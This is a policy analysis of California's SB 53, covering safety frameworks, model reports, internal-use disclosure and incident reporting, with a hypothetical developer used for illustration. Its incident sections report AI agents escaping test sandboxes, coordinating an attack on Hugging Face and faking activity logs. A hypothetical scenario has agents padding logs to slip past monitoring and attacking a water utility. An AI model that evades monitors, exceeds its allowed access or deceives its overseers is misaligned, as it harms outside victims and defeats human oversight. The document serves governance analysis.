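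Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one company pauses while less careful companies continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

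The argument is reasonable, but the old policy already allowed for this problem. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed similar capabilities without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 went further. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it is in the lead, so competition alone can remove the promise before any rival has released a dangerous model.

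Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to publish risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Instead of promising to stop, it offers more information about how it decides whether to continue. It also argues that the best way to achieve its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate, an approach closer to licensing than to SB 53.

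Anthropic was open about the main change and defended it in a published account of more than 14,000 words. But Zhu found 86 material changes in the revision. Anthropic clearly identified 28 of them in its account and gave no indication of 27, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of emerging capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

*Responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an Anthropic employee, argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that people had too readily taken it for a binding promise. That is correct about the policy, but it also means the pledge offered little protection. The pledge would have mattered most when stopping was expensive, which is also when Anthropic would have had the strongest reason to change it.

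SB 53 might not have made the old pledge enforceable anyway. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. It issued the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. A company can therefore leave its ambitious promises out of the document that is legally binding. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, according to AGORA's copy of the law, so the Attorney General could perhaps argue that the voluntary policy counts too.

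By July 2026 Anthropic had also revised its compliance framework three times, and each revision altered some of the thresholds or risk tiers. Anthropic published a changelog, but Zhu found that it had removed the earlier versions from its website, so outsiders could not check the changelog against them.

### The case for letting companies write the standards

The main argument for letting companies write their own standards is that they know the most. California's legislature had this in mind when it wrote in SB 53's findings that policymakers could "leverage industry expertise". A legislature that set its own threshold for dangerous biological knowledge would probably choose a bad one.

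The study by Stelling and colleagues supports this argument for some parts of a framework but not others. Even a combination of the best provisions from all twelve companies would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. The same combination would score 75 percent on governance, while the median company scored 20 percent. Governance includes internal audits and risk committees, which banks and nuclear operators have used for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which a government could require without any special knowledge of AI.

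Defenders also argue that the science is too unsettled for fixed rules. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Companies need room to replace a bad measure with a better one, but Google DeepMind removed a number without replacing it with another. In June 2026 xAI dropped a requirement that its models be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk. Scientific uncertainty also can't explain why a company would fail to list its changes, since it can compare two versions of its own document without settling any scientific question.

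The most persuasive argument may be that published frameworks let outsiders compare companies. When one company makes a specific promise, its rivals can less easily claim that such a promise is impossible. G42 committed to annual outside audits of its compliance, for example, and companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Comparing versions of a framework also shows when a company has weakened its commitments. Meta recorded in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

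When developers compare themselves with competitors, their safety standards can fall as well as rise. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, and Google DeepMind's allows it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. If enough companies adopt such clauses, one company's careless release could lead several others to weaken their commitments.

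A vague framework also makes it harder for critics to show that a developer has broken it. Campaigners have accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, but they would struggle to make the same accusation against Harrow. They could show that Dunmore's framework is better, and customers or employees might care, but SB 53 sets no minimum threshold that would force Harrow to match it.

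## Published reports on individual models

A model report covers a single model, so readers can use it to check whether the company followed its safety framework. Many developers published such reports before SB 53, usually calling them model cards or system cards. The law lets developers put the required information in one of these documents.

### What the law asks for

Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Dunmore could copy most of this from its sales pages, and a reader couldn't tell from any of it whether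 the model is dangerous.

Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework for that model. Each developer's own framework determines which assessments it has to summarize, so a company whose framework requires few assessments can publish a report with little in it.

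The report doesn't have to give the model's size, its training data or the computing used to train it, so readers can't use the report to check whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations that makes the report compulsory.

SB 53 also leaves "substantially modified" undefined, and a large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether an update qualifies. Suppose Dunmore counts an update as substantial only if it raises the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by at least 10 percent over the previous version. Five updates that each raised the score by 8 percent would raise it by 47 percent in total without requiring a new report.

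### What the reader has to trust

For the virus trial in the earlier example, Dunmore could report that it compared novices with and without the model, that the model gave "moderate" help, that an outside firm tested the safeguards, and that it added filters before release. Those four statements would arguably cover all four summaries.

The reader would have to trust Dunmore on almost everything important. They would see the word "moderate", but not that the share of volunteers with a workable plan rose from 8 to 20 percent. They wouldn't know whether the outside firm had two days with the model or two months, and Dunmore could also comply by saying that no outsider was involved. Dunmore wouldn't have to summarize another trial that its framework didn't call for, even if its results were worse. A serious omission might still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but someone would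 have to discover it first.

Developers have published less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what thirteen companies disclosed about their flagship models before SB 53 took effect. Twelve published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM provided the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers couldn't tell whether a model had solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

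SB 53 should improve on this by requiring every large frontier developer to say something about risk, but it doesn't require a test that others can repeat. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to disclose selectively and suggests outside audits and independent tests as a check.

### Redactions

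A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

Companies can interpret trade secrecy broadly. Google told Wan and colleagues that it withheld how much computing it used in training because competitors might combine the figure with other details to work out its approach. Anthropic gave the same stock sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 items in the assessment. Neither company was making a redaction under SB 53, but both would probably use similar arguments if they did.

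The word "summaries" may matter more than redaction, because a company that discloses more can have more to justify. Dunmore would have to justify blacking out three lines of its full test results, but if it published a paragraph with no numbers instead, it would arguably have redacted nothing and owe no explanation.

### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside firm mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count, and neither does letting employees use it.

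Suppose Dunmore finishes training a model on 1 February, and the next day its staff start using it to write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successor. Dunmore does not have to publish a report on the model until customers can use it on 1 June, and never has to if it keeps the model to itself. The state would receive confidential summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

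Tying the report to release makes less sense when a model does the company's own research than when the main danger is misuse by outsiders. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a model used for research could manipulate safety work, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of later models. This could happen if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, or if an attacker had tampered with it. Customers could then receive a flawed successor without knowing the earlier model existed, because SB 53 doesn't require the successor's report to name the models that helped build it.

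AI companies already use their models internally. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", after 24 hours of safety testing. Anthropic also reported that staff were on average four times as productive with it. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

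### A proposal for disclosing internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose a set of questions for developers to answer about the models they use for AI research, engineering, testing and other work that shapes their systems. The questions also cover models that developers sell, since a developer may give its own copy more freedom and more sensitive access than any customer gets.

| Heading | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
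|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and coding; share of internal computing they use | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up their own internal work |
| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals proprietary methods; attracts criticism if people check little of the work |
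| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards; exposes weak ones |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Damages the company's reputation; discourages it from examining itself; lets rivals with similar weaknesses excuse their own |

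The main proposed response to these risks is to publish a general summary and share the sensitive details in confidence with regulators and trusted evaluators. A company could also delay disclosing some facts, such as how an internal model is related to a forthcoming product.

This seems to address concerns about trade secrets and security well, but Charnock and colleagues concede that it can't stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. That is arguably a reason for disclosure rather than a drawback. The worry about self-examination, which also came up in the tobacco case, is more serious, and keeping the findings confidential would reduce it only by telling the public less.

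One suggestion is that companies unwilling to answer every question start with four: what worrying behaviour they monitor and how they will respond to it; how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public ones; what safeguards are in place; and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. The last is probably the most useful, because an answer such as "30 percent" would be hard to make sound better than it is and easy to compare with the next quarter's.

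They would have developers report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a regular report to an extra section in each system card, because a company may use a model for research unrelated to its next release.

Outsiders would still struggle to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks. But they think it has little incentive to mislead, because its published framework leaves a record that others can hold against it. That seems optimistic, since a record exposes a false claim only if someone later obtains contrary evidence.

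Direct access can provide that evidence. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. SB 53 doesn't require companies to grant such access.

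### Whether companies now publish more

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues compile, has measured what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks. For each company's flagship model, the team decides whether the company has disclosed enough about each of 100 items. In the 2025 edition, 34 items concern what went into the model, such as data and computing; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern its distribution and use.

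Two researchers score each item independently, and the company can then respond with corrections or new information. In 2025 those responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average. Like the framework scores, the index measures what companies disclose, not how they behave. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives the same caution about its own scorecard, which covers disclosure after release.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2024, companies satisfied 46 percent of the items on a model's inputs, 61 percent of those on the model itself and 65 percent of those on its distribution and use. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

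Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reported the 17-point fall but noted that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made several of the others stricter.

The companies in the index had also changed. Four were new, and none of those scored above 32. Wan and colleagues and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) report score changes that imply an average fall of only 5 or 6 points for the nine companies in both editions. IBM gained 31 points and the enterprise AI company Writer gained 16, while the other seven fell, including Mistral by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

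Some of the fall may also reflect companies putting less work into the index. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write their own reports for it, compared with 30 percent in 2025. The team had to assemble the information on Anthropic and Mistral itself, and companies assessed that way scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own reports.

The strongest evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing specific facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing it used for training. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its later model it gave the type of chip and the total hours, not the number of chips. The headline figure overstates the decline, but several important developers did publish less in 2025 than a year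 earlier.

The new laws can't account for the scores. Wan and colleagues assessed the flagship models of May 2025, and SB 53 took effect the following January. They also think the EU's code of practice came too late to affect the scores. Companies that signed it scored 11 points higher than those that didn't, but this may only be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

The effect of European law may be easier to see in future editions than that of SB 53. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team designed its items on data to match the official template. Training data is also one of the subjects on which companies score worst. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly, because most of the 100 items cover things the law doesn't require. A better sign that SB 53 was working would be if Google, Meta and xAI published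 risk results when they release a model, since none of them earned that point in 2025. Even then, the cause might be pressure from European regulators or customers.

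## Reporting incidents, and the 2026 attacks the law did not cover

A model report describes a model on the day of its release. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, whether customers are using the model or it is still inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

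### What counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report to Cal OES.

The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including altering or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury. If criminals copied Dunmore's weights, Dunmore would not have to report the theft under this heading until someone was hurt or killed, even though it could never get the copy back.

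The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The harm would apparently have to meet the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so a cyberattack by Dunmore's model that injured nobody and cost its victims $900 million would fall short of the required $1 billion.

The third is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and property damage alone does not qualify.

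The fourth is deception, the only kind that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Dunmore might have to report a model that hid its actions from Dunmore's monitoring during ordinary programming work, but not one that did so in a test Dunmore had built to elicit such behavior.

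A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened. If Dunmore lost control of a model that was about to hurt someone for the first time, the rule would apply only if the model had also deceived the company in the way the fourth kind describes.

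The report can be brief. Cal OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more later, but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered more incidents. The July 2025 version counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident whether or not anyone was hurt, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It also counted loss of control that damaged property, and deception outside a test even if the deception did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. In September the committee recorded that amendments made "to address opposition concerns" had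 limited some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

### Other deadlines and definitions

New York and Illinois will require faster reports of much the same incidents. Both laws set a 72-hour deadline, according to METR's (2026) summary of frontier AI rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that in New York the 72 hours start when the developer forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That could be well before an internal investigation confirms the incident.

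Like California and New York, Illinois covers weight theft that results in death or injury, catastrophic risks that materialize, and deception of the developer, according to the consultancy KPMG. It is therefore unclear whether either law would have covered the July attack, even if both had been in force, and a shorter deadline makes no difference to an incident that falls outside the definition.

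The European rules cover more kinds of harm. Under the EU's code of practice, as METR summarizes it, the deadline depends on what happened.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
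| New York, from 2027 | Nearly the same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Nearly the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | State emergency agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
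| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

European reports must also contain much more, including an analysis of the root cause, a description of the chain of events and a list of corrective measures. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

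The July attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed the code. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI might therefore have been able to justify leaving that model out of a European report, but not leaving out any model it already sold in Europe. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until 2 August.

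### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which draws largely on OpenAI's own account, describes an internal test of how well the company's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, to see their full ability. It ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model that work through a task with little supervision, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet.

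The agents got out of the test environment. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to look. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later found that the agents had worked together. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some also faked parts of their activity logs.

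### Applying the definition

On 10 August, a state Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". As reported, neither Snow nor the spokesperson went through the four kinds of incident one by one.

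Weight theft is the easiest type of incident to rule out, because the published accounts do not describe anyone taking or altering the weights of OpenAI's models. Nobody was injured in the attacks either.

The attack resembles one of the causes of catastrophic risk listed in SB 53, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it was far too small to qualify. KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data, and no published account suggests damage near $1 billion.

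OpenAI seems to have lost control of the agents. Newsom's September order to state agencies treated the recent hackings as examples of "loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But the law did not cover this loss of control because it caused no death or injury. The July 2025 draft probably would have covered it, because Hugging Face's costs in dealing with the intrusion could have qualified as property damage.

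The deception category is much harder to dismiss. Agents that fake their activity logs appear to be deceiving the company that relies on those logs to monitor them. KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the sort of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the test is designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer for the company could reply that deceiving a monitoring system is a normal part of hacking, so a hacking test with the filters off invites it.

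OpenAI could also argue that the deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and the damage was limited. But hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on an outside company while some of them hid what they were doing. If that does not indicate a greater risk of a much larger cyberattack, it is hard to think of a harmless incident that would.

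Snow spoke in early August, and METR and Redwood published their findings late that month, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His answer seems right for three of the four kinds of incident. For the fourth, deception, the published facts support a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have filed a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack.

Senator Scott Wiener blamed the 2024 veto. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local, citing several ways the bill could have applied. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener had earlier told KQED he still thought SB 53 was strong.

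SB 1047's 72-hour deadline might not have changed much in this case. A developer's time to report starts when it discovers an incident, and Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argued that a different part of the vetoed bill would have let the state start setting up compulsory audits and made companies take more precautions against losing control of their models.

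### How the public found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, apparently by AI agents, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. California's reporting system played no part in any of this, and a report under SB 53 would have gone to Cal OES rather than the public.

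The fullest account came from METR and Redwood, who could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A government would therefore learn much less from their report about the company than about the agents.

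Further incidents also came out piecemeal. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organizations. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack, shortly before that disclosure, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had revealed no similar incidents, but KQED warned that some might still have occurred. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that Meta then disclosed a breakout of its own within days of OpenAI's announcement. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

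Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. By November, the governor had proposed changes to the law. The announcement, published by Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many incident reports it has received. SB 53 requires it to produce an anonymized, combined summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. A low number could mean that little had gone wrong, that the definition of an incident had excluded most of what did, or that developers were ignoring the law. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

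### Near misses

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

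The United flight was a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not. Under a rule like most of SB 53's, United would not have had to report it. The irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May might have been a similar warning. If OpenAI had been required to report it, officials could have asked, before the agents reached Hugging Face, whether the test environment was secure. Other developers running similar tests could have checked their own test environments.

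But a rule that covers everything unusual would produce more reports than the office could handle. Suppose Dunmore's agents carry out 200,000 test tasks a month, and in one of every 1,000 an agent tries something its instructions forbid. Reporting each attempt would produce 200 reports a month. If an official needed half a day for each, Dunmore's reports alone would occupy about five full-time staff, and most of the reports would describe attempts that the safeguards had blocked. If one attempt in 100 got out of the test environment, a rule limited to actual escapes would produce two reports a month, few enough for officials to read properly.

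Aviation handles this with separate channels. American aircraft operators must immediately notify accident investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have also been able to report lesser problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go straight to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for someone who broke a rule by accident and sent in a report within ten days. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, far too many to investigate individually but enough to reveal a confusing runway sign or a badly written procedure.

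California has no equivalent for AI. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, but not near misses involving the most powerful ones. A company's lawyers would probably advise against volunteering a near miss, because doing so would bring no protection from penalties and Cal OES could pass the incident reports it receives to other state agencies or the federal government.

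The aviation system would be difficult to copy, however. A pilot's report is one among thousands from many airlines, so removing the name usually hides who sent it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone who follows the industry could often guess which one wrote an anonymous report about a new model. A company also has more to lose than a pilot, since its rivals might learn how it tests its models. Confidentiality and some protection from penalties would help, but a voluntary system might still miss the incidents that companies found most embarrassing.

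A compulsory rule with a lower threshold would avoid that problem. It could require a full report whenever a model left its test environment or reached an outsider's systems without permission, and a monthly count of the attempts that safeguards blocked. The count would show whether such attempts were becoming more common without anyone having to read a report on each one. It would still depend on developers noticing the attempts and counting them in the same way.

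Ziosi says that how California chooses to sort incident information will help shape its approach for years, and that the state will need to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Because SB 53 covers so few developers, California may be better placed to lower its reporting threshold than a state supervising hundreds of companies. If a wider rule at first produced too many reports, Cal OES could probably find out why by talking to each developer.

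### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

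The July attack would easily fit OpenAI's definition. The definition would leave out a model that escaped onto the internet without threatening anyone's confidential information. OpenAI had disclosed a similar case on 20 July, when it said it had paused an unreleased model that had got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The definition would also leave out an agent that only faked its logs inside OpenAI, although the request for better internal security might help prevent that.

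In the part of its statement that Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor for serious incidents but does not mention a duty to report them to the state. If the legislature adopted that proposal without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI might notice the next attack sooner and still not have to report it.

Accounts differ on how far OpenAI had changed its position. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed the company among SB 53's opponents in 2025. Diario TI sees a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom argued against a patchwork of state rules without naming the bill. Either way, a company that had just been through such an incident was publicly asking for broader duties, which makes it harder for other developers to call those duties unworkable.

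In his order of 18 September, Newsom went further than OpenAI on reporting. He asked state agencies how to expand mandatory incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio. The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting, but developers would not have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face unless the legislature changed the law.

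## What goes to the public and what goes only to government

Under SB 53, developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports. They report confidentially to the state on serious incidents and on the risks from models they use internally. If California widened its definition of an incident, Cal OES would receive more reports, but the public still wouldn't see them. Officials in the European Union receive much more information than officials in California do, though the public there may receive less.

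### Who reads what

The table shows who receives each kind of information. The California column comes from AGORA's copy of SB 53. The European column comes from the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code applies to companies that have signed it.

| Information | California | European Union |
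|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | AI Office; public summary only if necessary for managing systemic risk |
| Model report | Public, with redactions | AI Office, almost always unredacted; public summary on the same condition |
| Risks from internal use | Summaries to Cal OES, normally every three months; exempt from public-records requests | AI Office, as part of the model report |
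| Incident reports | Cal OES; exempt from public-records requests | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Yearly summary of incidents | Anonymized and combined; to the Legislature and Governor from 1 January 2027 | The code does not require one |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | No general duty to hand them over | AI Office, on request |

California officials see the same redacted frameworks and model reports as everyone else. The EU's AI Office receives the full model report by the time the model goes on the market, and companies can redact it only on the basis of national security law. A company acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report.

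According to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the code, the full report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For Dunmore's virus trial, an official could read some of what the model told the volunteers instead of relying on the word "moderate".

Under the code, the European public might get nothing. Signatories have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, which seems to leave the first judgement to the company. They don't have to publish one for a model that meets the code's test for being as safe as an earlier, safe model. But a company that SB 53 also covers must post a report on its website, where Europeans can read it.

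California is most secretive about the risks from developers' internal use of their own models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their assessments of those risks, but late amendments removed the requirement, according to a September 2025 analysis from the California Legislature. Cal OES must now limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the office forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention forwarding the summaries on internal use. The office's yearly report covers only incidents. Legislators could therefore write the next AI law without learning what developers had told the state about the models they use internally.

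The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53 exempts incident reports, the summaries on internal use, and reports from employees. The state constitution requires the Legislature to explain such limits, and its explanation was that these documents might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". But the exemption covers the whole document, including harmless facts such as the date, and never expires.

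The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account, and it applies only to incident reports sent to Cal OES. If Dunmore made an urgent 24-hour report to local police, a journalist could request it, though the police might be able to rely on a separate exemption for investigations.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Suppose Dunmore's internal coding agents discover that the company's monitoring software skips log entries longer than 10,000 characters. They pad their entries to hide their activity, then write a program that breaks into the control software used by water utilities. They try it on a real utility, whose staff have to run the pumps by hand for a day. Nobody is hurt. Dunmore finds out on 3 March, decides that the deception makes this a critical safety incident, and reports it to Cal OES by 18 March.

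Some of the details are dangerous to publish. Anyone with the program could attack other utilities, so Dunmore shouldn't release it or explain how it works until those utilities have installed a fix, which could take months. The gap in the monitoring software is also worth hiding from attackers, and perhaps from future models, which might learn about it from their training data. But Dunmore could probably close the gap in a few days, and there would then be little reason to keep it secret.

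Trade secrets justify withholding less. If the agents were working on a new training method that Dunmore's competitors would want to know about, the public report can leave the method out, because readers can understand the incident without it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar division, in which an incident report describes the hazardous use but leaves out the model's architecture, training methods, computing and data.

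Confidentiality could also make companies more candid. If an engineer had noticed the long log entries in February and a manager had decided they weren't worth investigating, Dunmore would be more willing to admit this in a confidential report than in a press release. Other companies could learn a lot from the admission.

Keeping reports confidential does little to make companies more candid with California. Dunmore could leave the manager out of its short statement to Cal OES, and a company worried about a lawsuit has little reason to be frank even if journalists can't read the report.

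### Testing the reasons for publicity

The water utility needs to know whose agents broke in and what they changed, and it might want Dunmore to pay for the overtime. If Harrow has bought the same monitoring software, Harrow needs to know about the gap before its own agents find it. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell either of them, and its list of bodies to which Cal OES may forward a report doesn't include victims or other developers. Cal OES could perhaps issue a general warning without sharing the report, but it has no duty to.

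Neither the utility nor Harrow needs a public announcement, though, because a private call would be faster and wouldn't alert attackers. Publication would help more if the agents had erased their tracks and Dunmore didn't know which utilities they had attacked.

Outsiders can't check how officials handle incident reports unless some details are public. If Cal OES received Dunmore's report and did nothing until June, nobody outside could complain, because they wouldn't know the report existed. The next yearly summary would be due almost ten months after Dunmore discovered the incident. It would not name Dunmore, and SB 53 doesn't require it to include the office's response time. To ask sensible questions, a journalist would need only the date of the report, the kind of incident, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether Dunmore had fixed the cause.

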